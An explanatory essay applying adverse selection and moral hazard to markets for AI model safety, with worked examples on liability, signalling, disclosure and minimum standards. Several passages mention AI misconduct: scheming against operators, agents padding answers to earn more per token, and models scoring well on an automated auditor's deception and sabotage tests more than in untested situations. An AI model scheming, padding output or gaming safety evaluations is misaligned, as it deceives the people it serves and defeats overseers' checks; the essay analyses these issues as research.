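# Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in Markets for AI Model Safety

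## What is the difference between a hidden type and hidden effort?

Adverse selection and moral hazard are two market failures that can arise when one party to a deal knows something that the other cannot observe. In adverse selection, the hidden thing is a *type*, a property of the product itself, such as a fault in a used car that only its owner knows about. Buyers cannot tell which products are good, so they offer too little for the good ones, and the sellers of those products leave the market. In moral hazard, the hidden thing is *effort*. A party is less careful than it should be because nobody can observe its effort and others bear part of the loss, as when a householder with fire insurance grows careless about candles. Economists developed both theories mainly in the 1960s and 1970s, usually using insurance, used goods and employment as examples.

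The sale of AI models can involve both a hidden type and hidden effort. The hidden type is a property of the model that the buyer cannot observe. The most important such property for safety is the model's disposition, which is its stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, including untested ones. For example, a coding model may write sound code in every trial and still tend to leave security holes in unusual projects. Hidden effort is safety work by the developer, before or after the sale, whose amount and quality the buyer cannot observe. It includes filtering dangerous material out of the training data, searching for failures before release, and watching for misuse afterwards.

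### The parties and the timeline

The developer is the firm that trains the model. A deployer builds the model into a product, and the people who use the product are users. A buyer is any deployer or user who pays. A third party is anyone who is harmed without taking part in a sale.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives an example that includes most of these parties. Several competing travel agencies add a chatbot to their customer service, and all of them rent the underlying language model from one provider. The agencies are deployers and the travellers are users. If the chatbot gives a traveller unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, while the provider, in Tsoy's basic model, loses nothing directly. If the chatbot invented a scandal about a hotel owner, the owner would be a third party. In the model, the provider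 first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each agency over the fee, and only then do the agencies add safety training of their own. The provider underinvests in this model because bargaining leaves it with only part of the value that its safety work creates, not because its effort is hidden, since the agencies know what it has invested when they bargain.

Real buyers know much less, and at the point of sale they have a poor view of both the model and the work that went into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, divides the making of an AI system into six stages: collecting data, pre-training on that data, post-training (which refines the model's behaviour), integration with other software, deployment, and monitoring with updates. For a buyer, these form a timeline of training, testing, sale, use and updates.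 The steps overlap because developers typically alternate between post-training and tests until the results meet their specifications, and different firms sometimes carry out different stages. Some developers disclose a good deal about this work, but according to the same report the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed, safeguarded and evaluated. Published test results do not fill this gap, because systems often perform well in tests before release and worse in real conditions.

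### Hidden type: adverse selection

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account of adverse selection. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called it probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information. A lemon, in American slang, is a bad car. Someone who buys a new car does not know whether it is a lemon. After driving it for some time, the owner has a fair idea, but a stranger looking to buy it used does not. Since buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, both must sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them, and most of the used cars sold are lemons.

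With many grades of quality, the market can disappear altogether. Akerlof supposed that quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and that owners value a car at *x* while potential buyers value it at 1.5*x*, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value that average car at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. This holds for every *p*, so no car is sold, even though buyers would pay enough for each one if they could see its quality. Akerlof found the same pattern in health insurance for people over 65, and the term "adverse selection" comes from the insurance trade. As the premium rises, healthier people drop out, the remaining applicants are sicker on average, and the insurer may find no premium at which it can sell.

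The same argument applies to AI. Suppose a safe model is worth 100 to a buyer and costs its developer 70 to supply, while an unsafe model is worth 20 and costs 10. Half the models are safe. Buyers who cannot tell them apart value a model at 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60, and offer 60. This is less than the 70 a safe model costs, so the developers of safe models withdraw. Buyers work out that only unsafe models remain, and the price falls to 20. If buyers could see the type, each safe model would create a gain of 30 and each unsafe one a gain of 10, for an average of 20. With hidden types, only the unsafe half is sold, and the gain averaged over all models is 5.

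The developers' models in this example differ in ways buyers cannot see, but nobody has lied or neglected a duty. If at least five in eight of the models had been safe, buyers would have offered 70 or more, and both kinds would have stayed on the market. Even then, safe models would sell for less than they are worth. The figures leave out harm to third parties. If each unsafe model did more than 10 of such harm, the trade in unsafe models, which is the only trade that survives in the example, would be a net loss to society.

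Economists call an outcome *pooling* when good and bad types look the same, and *separating* when buyers can tell them apart. Either side of the market can try to separate the types. In signalling, the informed seller takes a step that would cost a seller of a worse product more. In screening, the uninformed party offers tests or a choice of terms that lead different types to reveal themselves. An outsider can also supply certification, which is a statement about the model itself. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licensing among the institutions that arise to counter uncertainty about quality.

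### Hidden effort: moral hazard

Moral hazard was first a concern of insurers. Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, observed that insurance works best against events outside the insured person's control, but that few events are entirely beyond it. Carelessness, for example, affects the chance of a fire. The cost of an illness depends partly on which doctor the patient chooses and how readily that doctor prescribes expensive treatment. Wide insurance cover also tends to increase the demand for care. Arrow thought surgery and hospital treatment suffered less from this problem than general practice, probably because other people can see what happens there.

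When Arrow and Akerlof wrote, adverse selection and moral hazard were not yet fully separate terms. Arrow mentioned adverse selection only in passing, when describing an insurance plan that charges everyone the same premium and loses its healthiest members to cheaper rivals. Akerlof wrote in a footnote that moral hazard in its broader sense included adverse selection. The terms are now distinct, and *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) shows formally what is particular to hidden effort.

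Holmstrom considered a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. The agent privately chooses an action *a*, which can be read as effort. Effort and luck together produce a result *x*. The principal sees *x* but not *a*, so any payment must depend on *x* alone. Tying pay to results gives the agent a reason to work, but it also exposes the agent to luck, and an agent who dislikes risk must be compensated for bearing it. The best available contract balances incentives against risk, and it leaves the parties worse off than if the principal could see the effort.

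In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine can be expected to run before it breaks down. If the owner could observe the effort, the best contract would pay a flat wage of 1/4 for an effort of 1. When the owner sees only how long the machine runs, the wage starts at 1/16 for an immediate breakdown and rises with running time, and the repairman chooses an effort of 1/2, which halves the machine's expected life. Holmstrom then added a component the repairman can't control. If the owner can find out which component failed, the contract can pay the repairman more when the failure was outside his control, and both sides can gain. His general result is that any signal that carries extra information about effort, however noisy, has value if it costs nothing to obtain and use. An AI buyer is in a similar position when a product fails and the fault may lie in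 the developer's model or in the deployer's software around it.

The same values, 100 for a safe model and 20 for an unsafe one, can illustrate hidden effort in AI if we ignore the costs of supply. Safety work costs the developer 30 and raises the chance that the model turns out safe from 0.3 to 0.8. A safe model is worth 80 more than an unsafe one, so the work creates 0.5 × 80 = 40 of expected value, which is 10 more than it costs. But if the price cannot depend on the work, a developer who skips it saves 30 and loses no revenue. Buyers expect this, so they offer 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44, although they would pay 84 for a model whose developer had done the work.

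A payment on failure can give the developer a reason to do the safety work. Suppose the developer owes the buyer *L* if the model proves unsafe. It expects to pay 0.7*L* without the work and 0.2*L* with it. The work saves it 0.5*L*, which covers the cost of 30 if *L* is at least 60. At *L* = 60, a buyer will pay up to 96 for the model, the expected 84 plus 12 in expected compensation. The developer pays out that 12 on average, spends 30 on safety and keeps 54. This is 10 more than the 44 it earned by skipping the work, and equals the net value lost to hidden effort.

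Such a promise to pay or put things right if the product fails is a warranty. A bonus for success can serve the same purpose as a penalty for failure. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, describe a gold mine whose owner cannot see whether the miner works hard. A bonus of 100, payable only on a large find, raises the owner's expected profit from 1,000 to about 1,433. Arrow had made the related point that a patient who paid a doctor strictly by results would have no reason to worry that the doctor knew more than the patient.

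The figure of 60 depends on three conditions. First, the developer must be indifferent to risk. Holmstrom notes that moral hazard can then be avoided altogether, which is why he assumes a risk-averse agent. Second, the developer must be able to pay the full damages it might owe. A firm that cannot is *judgment-proof*, and the threat of damages does not fully deter it. If the developer in the example could lose at most 40, the safety work would save it only 20 in expected payments, and it would skip the work. Third, someone must establish that the failure occurred. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, lists this as a separate difficulty called non-verifiability. Both parties may have seen what happened and still be unable to prove it to a court. Where payment by results fails, the remaining option is to observe the effort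 more directly through an audit. An audit is an outsider's check of the developer's work, while certification is a statement about the model.

Buyers face a different problem in each of the two AI examples. When types are hidden, they know that half of the models are safe but not which half, and a reliable label on each model would solve the problem. When effort is hidden, buyers can work out from the developer's incentives that it has skipped the safety work, and they price the model accordingly. Telling them so would change nothing, because they would still have no way to make the developer's income depend on the work.

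### Why the usual timing rule fits AI badly

Textbooks often separate adverse selection from moral hazard by whether the problem arises before or after the contract. Rauba and colleagues give the usual rule, that adverse selection concerns what the agent knows about its own type before the contract and moral hazard concerns its actions afterward. The rule suits the classic cases, since a car's faults exist before the sale and a driver's carelessness comes after the insurance policy begins.

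In AI, most of the safety work happens before the sale, and this work produces the model's type. The developer's work during training and testing is effort, since it is costly, hidden from the buyer and easy to cut short, but by the time of the sale its result is a property of the model. The developer's effort continues after the sale, when it monitors and updates the model while customers use it.

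| Stage | What the developer does out of the buyer's sight | What happens to the model's type |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Chooses data, trains the model, corrects bad behaviour | The disposition takes shape |
| Testing | Looks for failures and decides which to repair | Some faults go and others stay |
| Sale | Decides what to tell buyers | The type is fixed for the moment |
| Use | Watches for failures and misuse, or does not | The type stays the same but meets new situations |
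| Updates | Repairs or retrains the model, or leaves it alone | A new type may replace the one that the buyer chose |

Updates fit the rule especially badly. A deployer may test a model carefully, sign a one-year contract and find in the third month that the developer has changed the model behind the service. The deployer then faces a new hidden type under an old contract. *Mechanism Design and Post-Contractual Hidden Knowledge* (Rasmusen, 2005) describes a mixed case, in which both sides know equally little when they sign and only the agent learns something afterwards. Some economists call this "post-contractual adverse selection" and others treat it as a form of moral hazard. For example, a developer may learn from its usage records, some months after the sale, that the model has a dangerous fault. The fault is part of the type, and whatever the developer then does about it is effort.

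A more useful test is whether the developer can still change the model's safety when the terms of sale begin to influence its decisions. For a finished model on offer today, the disposition is a type, and the price can only affect whether the developer sells. Safety work on the next model is still effort, and the price the developer expects will affect how much of it the developer does. This distinction changes how to read the first worked example. If the 70 is money the developer has already spent on training, an offer of 60 will not make it withdraw a safe model, because 60 is better than nothing. The loss comes with the next model, when the developer declines to spend 70 again.

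Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, set out a model that includes both a hidden type and hidden effort. An agent has a type *θ* and chooses an action *a*, which costs it *c*(*θ*, *a*). The job yields an output *Z*(*θ*, *a*), which rises with either variable but also depends partly on chance. The client can observe neither *θ* nor *a*, so it can only promise a payment that depends on the output, *p*(*Z*). The agent's payoff is *p*(*Z*) − *c*(*θ*, *a*) and the client's is *Z* − *p*(*Z*), and they make a deal only if each expects to gain. Adverse selection arises because the client cannot see *θ*, and moral hazard because it cannot see *a*. A client who sees only a bad output cannot tell whether it came from a poor type, low effort or bad luck.

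The paper then extends the model over time in two ways that suit AI. First, agents do not know their own type perfectly and must run costly experiments to learn about it. Second, an agent's type in the next period depends on its current type and action, which the paper writes as a function *h* of *θ* and *a*. For a developer, *h* describes training and updating, which turn unseen work into an unseen property of the product.

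Hidden types and hidden effort are harder to deal with together than either is alone, and in one respect this has been proved. *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang, 2020) studies a principal who sees only the outcome and faces agents of several types. With hidden actions and a single type, a computer can find the most profitable contract efficiently. With many types, the principal may do better by offering a menu of contracts from which each type picks its own, but finding the best menu, or even the best single contract, is computationally intractable. Even getting within a certain fixed percentage of the best possible profit is intractable in the worst case. The paper's example is a health insurer, who must attract customers of different health and also give each of them a reason to exercise and get regular check-ups.

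### Who counts as the agent

The word "agent" can mislead in this literature because it has two meanings. In economics the agent is the party who acts on another's behalf, and in a sale of AI that party is most naturally the developer. Many recent papers instead call the AI system the agent. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the agent is an AI worker that accepts jobs, and its type is its ability. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) likewise assumes that each AI agent has an unobservable level of ability at each task. LaCroix treats human beings as the principals and the machine as the agent. For Rauba and colleagues, even the principal can be an AI system that hands subtasks to other AI systems.

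This usage is legitimate for questions about supervising a machine, but for a question about markets the developer is the better choice, because remedies such as prices, warranties and damages work through someone who gains and loses money. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that financial rewards would change how an AI agent pursues its goals, and finds it unclear how anyone could impose a financial penalty on one. LaCroix adds that an artificial agent has no inherent values, only the objectives that people have programmed into it. There is no dispute that a company can save money on testing, but people still dispute whether an AI system can lie or cheat for its own gain, and *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* concedes that this makes moral hazard hard to quantify in its setting.

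Different papers can therefore classify the same behaviour differently. Zhang and colleagues note that customers often pay by the token, the small unit of text in which AI companies measure usage, which gives an AI agent an incentive to write needlessly long answers. They class this as moral hazard on the part of the AI agent. If the developer is treated as the agent instead, the tendency to pad answers is part of the model's hidden type, and the developer's failure to look for the tendency and train it away is hidden effort. The classification of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its operators did not intend, also depends on who is treated as the agent. Rauba and colleagues analyse it as the conduct of an agent with private information, but for someone deciding whether to buy the model, it is a defect in the product.

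## What would the market deliver if buyers could see safety, and what changes when they cannot?

The owner of a used car has to take its faults as given, but a developer can keep working until it has a safer model. The safety of the models on sale therefore depends on what developers expect to earn from it. *Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1995) examines how research, price and injury are linked for a single firm. It compares the case where buyers can see how safe the product is with the case where they cannot, and the difference measures the damage done by hidden safety. The full derivation is in the working paper, also titled *Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1992).

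### Drawing designs and setting a price

Daughety and Reinganum treat research as a series of random draws. Each draw costs the firm *k* and produces one design, which has a fixed probability *θ* of injuring someone per unit used. The firm learns *θ* at once but cannot repair the design, so it can get a safer product only by paying for another draw. It normally does best to choose a reservation level, the highest *θ* it will accept, and stop at the first design that is at least that safe. The firm then sets a price. Buyers cannot observe the research results, so they infer *θ* from the price and decide how much to buy. In AI terms, *θ* is the model's hidden type and the draws are the developer's hidden effort.

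An injury causes a total loss *L*, including legal costs. The firm is legally liable for a part *F* of this loss, whether or not it was careless, and the buyer bears the rest, *U*. At a price *p* and an injury probability *θ*, buyers purchase *a* − *b*(*p* + *θU*) units, so they treat the expected uncompensated loss as part of the price. Each unit costs the firm *c*(1 − *αθ*) to make, with *α* between 0 and 1, so safer units cost more. Daughety and Reinganum assume that *L* is greater than *αc*, so a safer design always reduces expected injury losses by more than it raises production costs.

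### When buyers can see safety

If buyers know *θ*, the firm's best price and its profit before research costs are:

*p* = ½ [*a*/*b* − *θU* + *c*(1 − *αθ*) + *θF*]

profit = (*b*/4) [*a*/*b* − *c*(1 − *αθ*) − *θL*]²

The firm bears the full cost of injuries whether the law places the loss on buyers or on the firm, so only the total loss *L* appears in the profit formula. Buyers pay less for a risky product if they must bear the loss themselves. If the firm is liable, they pay more, but the firm pays their claims.

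If *a* = 100, *b* = 1, *c* = 20, *α* = 0.5 and *L* = 50, a safe design with *θ* = 0.1 costs 19 per unit to make and causes an expected loss of 5, so the profit is ¼ × (100 − 19 − 5)² = 1,444. An unsafe design with *θ* = 0.5 costs 15 per unit to make but causes an expected loss of 25, so the profit is ¼ × (100 − 15 − 25)² = 900. These profits are the same however the law divides the loss of 50.

The prices do depend on the division. If the firm owes nothing, the safe design sells for 57 and the unsafe one for 45, because buyers want a discount for the risk. If the firm owes all 50, the safe design sells for 62 and the unsafe one for 70, because the price now includes the expected compensation. At *F* = 30, both sell for 60. A higher price therefore doesn't indicate a safer product, even when everyone is fully informed.

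Visible safety also gives the firm a reason to keep searching. Suppose these are the only two designs and each draw is equally likely to produce either. A firm with the unsafe design has an even chance of gaining 544 from another draw, so the draw is worth 272 on average. If a draw costs less than 272, the firm will keep drawing until it finds the safe design.

### When buyers cannot see safety

When buyers cannot see *θ*, a firm with an unsafe design wants them to believe the design is safe, so a firm with a safe design needs a price that an unsafe firm would not gain by copying. Daughety and Reinganum later solved a version with two types in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, and their formulas give exact figures for the example.

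Suppose the firm owes nothing for injuries. Buyers who believed the product was safe would purchase 95 − *p* units, and an unsafe unit costs 15 to make. An unsafe seller who copied the price *p* would therefore earn (*p* − 15)(95 − *p*). At a price of about 81, it would earn 900, no more than it earns by selling openly as unsafe. The safe seller therefore charges about 81 and sells about 14 units, whereas it would charge 57 and sell 38 if buyers could see safety. The high price is a credible signal because each lost sale costs the unsafe seller more, since its margin per unit is larger. Signaling this way reduces the safe seller's profit from 1,444 to about 846.

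When the firm owes 20 per injury, a low price signals safety instead of a high one. A safe unit now costs 21 and an unsafe one 25, including expected claims. The safe seller cuts its price from 59 to about 41 and sells about 56 units. An unsafe seller would not want to sell so much at so low a price, because every sale exposes it to a possible claim. The safe seller's profit is about 1,124, which is more than 846 but still less than it would earn if buyers were informed.

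| Firm's share of the 50 lost per injury | Safe design's price, safety visible | Safe design's price, safety hidden | Safe design's profit, safety visible | Safe design's profit, safety hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 81 | 1,444 | 846 |
| 20 | 59 | 41 | 1,444 | 1,124 |
| 50 | 62 | 62 | 1,444 | 1,444 |

The unsafe design earns 900 in every row. In the last row, buyers receive full compensation and have no reason to care about safety, so the safe seller gains nothing by signaling it. In this example, the distortion disappears once the firm bears about 46 of the 50.

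Daughety and Reinganum find the same pattern with a continuous range of designs. The riskiest design on sale keeps its full-information price, since no firm wants to be mistaken for its seller. Every safer design sells above its full-information price if *F* is less than *αc* and below it if *F* is greater. In both cases it earns less than it would if buyers could see *θ*. Buyers can still infer how safe a design is from its price. This outcome is milder than Akerlof's, in which good products leave the market, but it makes safety less profitable, which the firm considers when deciding how long to search.

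### How hidden safety changes the research

When *F* is greater than *αc*, the firm accepts riskier designs than it would if buyers could see *θ*. On average it does less research and sells products that are less safe. In the example with *F* = 20, replacing an unsafe design with a safe one adds only 224 to profit when buyers cannot see safety, so another draw is worth 112 instead of 272. If a draw costs 200, the firm sells the first design it draws, whereas with informed buyers it would keep drawing until it reached the safe design. The average probability of injury therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

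When *F* is less than *αc*, research can make the product less safe. If the firm owes nothing, the safe design earns 846 and the unsafe one earns 900, so a firm that draws the safe design first has an even chance of gaining 54 by drawing again. If a draw costs less than 27, the firm will discard the safe design and look for the unsafe one. Daughety and Reinganum suggest the example of a very safe drug made from a rare plant, whose maker then develops a cheaper, less safe synthetic version.

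This result depends on buyers having nothing but the price to go by. In Daughety and Reinganum's two-type version, the firm can also pay an independent party to verify its product's safety. With *F* = 0, a seller of the safe design would pay up to 598 for this (1,444 − 846). If verification costs less than 544, the safe design again earns more than the unsafe one. A rule requiring every firm to disclose would have the same effect on research whatever verification costs, because both types would pay for it and the safe one would keep its advantage of 544.

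A firm may want a minimum safety standard for its own products. The riskier the worst design on the market, the more every safer design must change its price to distinguish itself, so a seller of a safe product earns less because unsafe ones might exist. Daughety and Reinganum show that, when *F* is greater than *αc*, a firm that has not yet begun its research would gain from a rule that bars it from selling the riskiest designs it would otherwise accept. With *F* = 20 and a draw cost of 200, as before, a firm facing no standard sells whatever it draws first and expects to earn about 812 after research costs. If a standard bans the unsafe design, the firm needs two draws on average and spends 400, but buyers know that anything on sale is safe, so it can charge 59 and earn 1,444, or 1,044 after research costs.

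Under the standard in this example, buyers no longer get the safe product at the signalling price of 41. They lose about 284 on average, while the firm gains about 232. A developer's support for a minimum standard is therefore weak evidence that the standard would help its customers, though the standard might still help people outside the sale.

### Where the model fits AI badly

Daughety and Reinganum assume a monopoly, whereas AI developers compete. With several firms, buyers could compare prices, and a firm might pay for tests of a rival's product as well as its own. Daughety and Reinganum mention both as extensions and expect independent testing to reduce the distortion of prices.

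They also rule out bankruptcy by assuming the firm sells many products and can always meet the claims against this one. That is a strong assumption for a young company whose model could cause very large losses, and the results are sensitive to it. A judgment-proof developer that owed 20 per injury but could pay only 5 would behave as if *F* were 5. This is less than *αc*, which is 10 in the example, so unsafe designs would again earn more than safe ones.

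In the economic model, the firm knows the probability *θ* exactly as soon as it has a design, but an AI developer may not. The probability also stays the same after the sale, whereas a developer can update an AI model that customers are already using.

The assumption about production costs matters most for interpreting the results. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, safer units cost more to make, but much of the cost of making an AI model safe comes in training, before the first sale. Some safety measures, such as a filter that checks every answer, add to the cost of each use. Without them, a safe model may cost no more to run than an unsafe one, in which case *α* would be close to zero. If the developer also bears no liability, both types have the same unit cost, and Daughety and Reinganum show that no price can then separate them, because both types earn the same profit at any given price.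 A developer therefore has nothing to gain from paying for another draw.

### Failures that better information would not cure

A market with fully informed buyers may still provide too much or too little safety. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) describes an idealised market that provides the right amount. Buyers can see the firm's care before they purchase, and a court can verify it afterwards. Both sides know the same about the risk, and the firm learns nothing privately after the sale. The cost of care rises in proportion to output, and nobody outside the sale suffers harm. Buyers then subtract the expected harm from what they will pay, so the firm chooses the level of care that minimises the sum of production costs and harm. A monopolist and a competitive firm choose the same level. Liability would add only legal costs, so it is best to have none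 in this market.

AI does not meet the condition that the cost of care rises with output. Training a fault out of a model costs about the same whether the developer has one customer or a million. The cost of a draw in the earlier example is also fixed, and this causes a problem even when buyers can see *θ*. Suppose a draw costs 350. A firm with the unsafe design stops, because another draw is worth only 272 to it. But a safe design would also raise buyers' surplus (what the product is worth to them beyond what they pay) from 450 to 722. Including that gain, another draw is worth 408 on average, more than its cost. The firm stops too early because it cannot charge buyers for the whole benefit.

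Competition can reduce or increase this shortfall. In *Markets, torts and social inefficiency*, Daughety and Reinganum (2005) studied several firms that sell related products and whose safety efforts are visible and partly a fixed cost. Adding firms to the market lowers each firm's safety effort. Making the products more alike lowers each firm's effort at first and then raises it, because a safer product takes more sales from its rivals when customers can easily switch. If the products are close enough substitutes, firms spend more on safety than is best for society, because winning a rival's customers benefits the firm but not society as a whole.

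The AI provider in Tsoy's model invests too little in safety data for a similar reason, since bargaining leaves it with only a share *φ* of each deployer's gain. Its data also carries over imperfectly to any particular deployer's task, so Tsoy counts *n* points of it as *n* to the power *ρ* points of the deployer's own, with *ρ* below 1. When deployers pay by subscription and still do some training themselves, the provider's investment is *φ* to the power 1/(1 − *ρ*) times the level that would be best for the industry. If *φ* and *ρ* are both one half, the provider collects about a quarter of the safety data it should.

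In Tsoy's model, deployers who add their own training bring the final product to the same level of safety whatever the provider has done, so the provider's underinvestment does not make the product less safe. It does lead to duplicated work, because each deployer pays separately for training that the provider could have done once for all of them. Competition between the deployers also leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. They could all gain by paying the provider to do more, but this does not happen when they negotiate fees separately.

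Tsoy finds that if a regulator moves existing liability from deployers to the provider, safety and profits stay the same and only the access fee rises. Daughety and Reinganum find the same for visible safety, because in both cases informed parties adjust the price. Adding new liability raises investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it cannot, the extra cost can make the business less profitable and reduce investment. Tsoy applies these results only to ordinary errors that become rarer with more training data, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

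Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak rule can reduce safety even when everyone is fully informed. A general-purpose developer first brings a model to some level of safety, and a specialist who adapts it for a particular field may then make it safer. They share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and each party's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. If they split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25, and the final level is 0.5.

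Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49, which is below the level the two would have reached without the rule. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even if it receives a model with no safety work, so the developer contributes nothing. The specialist does all the safety work for almost no profit, and the final level falls to 0.49. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and the lowest of them lowers it the most. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in games of this form, for every division of revenue that leaves both parties a share, some weak minimum lowers safety.

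Minimum standards for both parties can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each party's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both would have liked to promise this much work, but without a binding rule each would have been tempted to do less when its turn came.

Unlike Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy does not find that a minimum standard for deployers backfires. He attributes the difference to their simplifying costs, leaving out competition between deployers, and not modeling bargaining directly. The timing of negotiation probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the parties agree on their shares before the developer does its work, so the developer can cut back on that work without losing its share. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee afterwards, and deployers who must meet a high standard will pay more for a model that already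 comes close to it. Whether a rule for deployers alone would backfire in practice may therefore depend on when AI companies settle their prices.

### Harm to people outside the sale

Buyers push firms towards safety by paying less for products that may hurt them, but third parties, who take no part in the sale, cannot. Daughety and Reinganum give the example of a company that spills petrol while transporting it to customers. The victims cannot bargain with the company beforehand, and its customers have no reason to demand a discount for a risk that falls on strangers. Even when the cost of safety rises in proportion to output, firms provide too little of it if third parties bear uncompensated losses.

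The two designs from the earlier example show the size of the error. If buyers can see *θ* and a draw costs 450, a firm with the unsafe design stops drawing. This is the right decision if injuries harm only buyers, because another draw is worth 408 to the firm and its buyers together. But if each injury also costs a bystander 50, the 30 units the firm sells of the unsafe design cause bystanders an expected 750 of harm, while the safe design would sell 38 units and cause 190. Another draw is then worth 688 to the firm, its buyers and bystanders together, well above its cost. The firm still stops, because neither its costs nor its customers' demand has changed.

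Better information for buyers would not help here, and with some AI products it could make matters worse. A fraudster who wants a model to write convincing scams would pay more for one he knew to be unsafe in this respect.

A developer that must compensate third parties has a reason to consider them, and if it responds by making the product safer, its customers benefit too. This effect is not certain, because a safer product also attracts more customers, and more use exposes more bystanders. Daughety and Reinganum find that greater exposure of third parties raises safety effort only if extra effort lowers the firm's total liability to them, after accounting for the additional sales. Tsoy similarly finds that counting uncompensated harm to consumers need not raise the best level of safety investment, since safety work also makes the product cheaper to supply and so increases its use.

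According to Daughety and Reinganum's survey, Polinsky and Shavell have argued that the law should make firms pay only for harm to third parties, because the market already makes them bear their customers' losses. The survey also reports Goldberg and Zipursky's objection that customers and third parties may be hard to tell apart. A person who smokes at home exposes the rest of the family, who are not customers but are closely connected to one. AI products raise the same difficulty. A traveller who uses an agency's chatbot has no contract with the developer of the underlying model, but the agency has a reason to demand a safer model because she can take her business elsewhere. Someone the chatbot defames has no such influence over the agency.

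### Has competition pushed developers towards alignment?

If buyers can see some aspect of safety and care about it, competition should reward the developers who provide it. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, claims that this has already happened. He was replying to the worry that companies racing to release more capable models will skimp on testing. In his view, the race has also given them strong incentives to build better tools for alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend).

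Rinehart's evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor. An AI agent holds realistic conversations with the model being tested and tries to draw out deception, sabotage, help with misuse, or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A second model scores the result. Rinehart reports that misalignment scores fell sharply over 2025 even as the models became more capable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made significant progress, but xAI did not. He quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, saying that developers now have a measure of alignment that they can work to improve, though not a perfect one.

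The argument is strongest for faults that annoy or endanger the customer. Deployers do not want a model that deceives their clients or sabotages their code. If they can easily switch to a rival's model, a safer model wins business, as Daughety and Reinganum describe. Audit scores help by making part of the hidden type visible, but they cover only the behaviour that the auditor provokes. Once developers use the score as a target, the model may improve more in the auditor's scenarios than in situations nobody has tested.

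Rinehart's evidence is much less informative about other parts of safety. A lower misalignment score does not show that a company spent longer testing its model before release, which was the original worry, or how well it protects the model from theft and monitors for misuse after the sale. The score does count a model's help with misuse, but most victims of misuse are third parties, and customers have little reason to pay for their protection. If developers have reduced such help anyway, fear of lawsuits, regulation or their staff's convictions may explain this better than competition for customers.

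It is also unclear how much competition contributed to the improvement. Better research methods could have produced the same trend, and xAI competes in the same market as the other three companies but has not made similar progress. Rinehart himself mentions Anthropic's Mythos model when he leaves open whether alignment can keep pace with capability, and he warns that the 2025 trend may not continue when models become ten times more capable.

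## Do developers know what type of model they are selling?

Adverse selection requires a seller who knows more than the buyer, as Akerlof's car owner and the firm in Daughety and Reinganum's model do. An AI developer learns about its model mainly by testing it, which costs money and can miss faults. A buyer may therefore face a developer who knows of a flaw and keeps quiet, one who is as ignorant as the buyer, or one who could have found out but chose not to.

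### What changes with the developer's knowledge

In the earlier example, a safe model is worth 100 to a buyer, an unsafe one is worth 20, and there are equal numbers of each. Suppose developers can use their models themselves instead of selling them, and that a safe model is worth 70 to its developer this way and an unsafe one 10. A developer who knows that its model is safe will refuse the buyers' offer of 60, the average value, so safe models leave the market.

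If the developer knows no more than the buyers, it values its model at 40 on average, so it accepts a price of 60. Every developer sells, and the average gain from trade is 20, the same as if everyone could see the types. Shared ignorance removes the adverse selection, but half the models on sale are still unsafe, and nobody knows which ones to repair. A law requiring developers to disclose known flaws would help buyers if developers knew their types, but these developers have no known flaws to disclose.

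A developer may decide not to run a test that would reveal its model's type. A fault in the model is still a hidden type, but the decision not to test is a matter of hidden effort, because testing takes work and buyers cannot see whether the developer did it. The problem has then become moral hazard, and a duty to disclose can have no effect until the developer has a reason to test.

Besides the cost of a test, a developer may avoid it because a bad result could delay a release or increase its legal liability. Suppose a model has an even chance of being unsafe, every unsafe model fails, and a court would make the developer pay 20 for a failure if it did not know the model was unsafe and 60 if it did. A developer who does not test expects to pay 10. One who tests and sells regardless of the result expects to pay 30, so testing is worthwhile only if the developer is willing to repair or withdraw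 an unsafe model. A court can remove this advantage of not testing by treating the developer as if it knew whatever a reasonable test would have shown.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Economists have studied the decision to test as a separate problem. Suppose a developer has finished a model and will sell it regardless. A test costs 10 and reveals the model's type with certainty. Buyers can verify any result the developer shows them, but if it shows them nothing, they cannot tell whether it ran the test.

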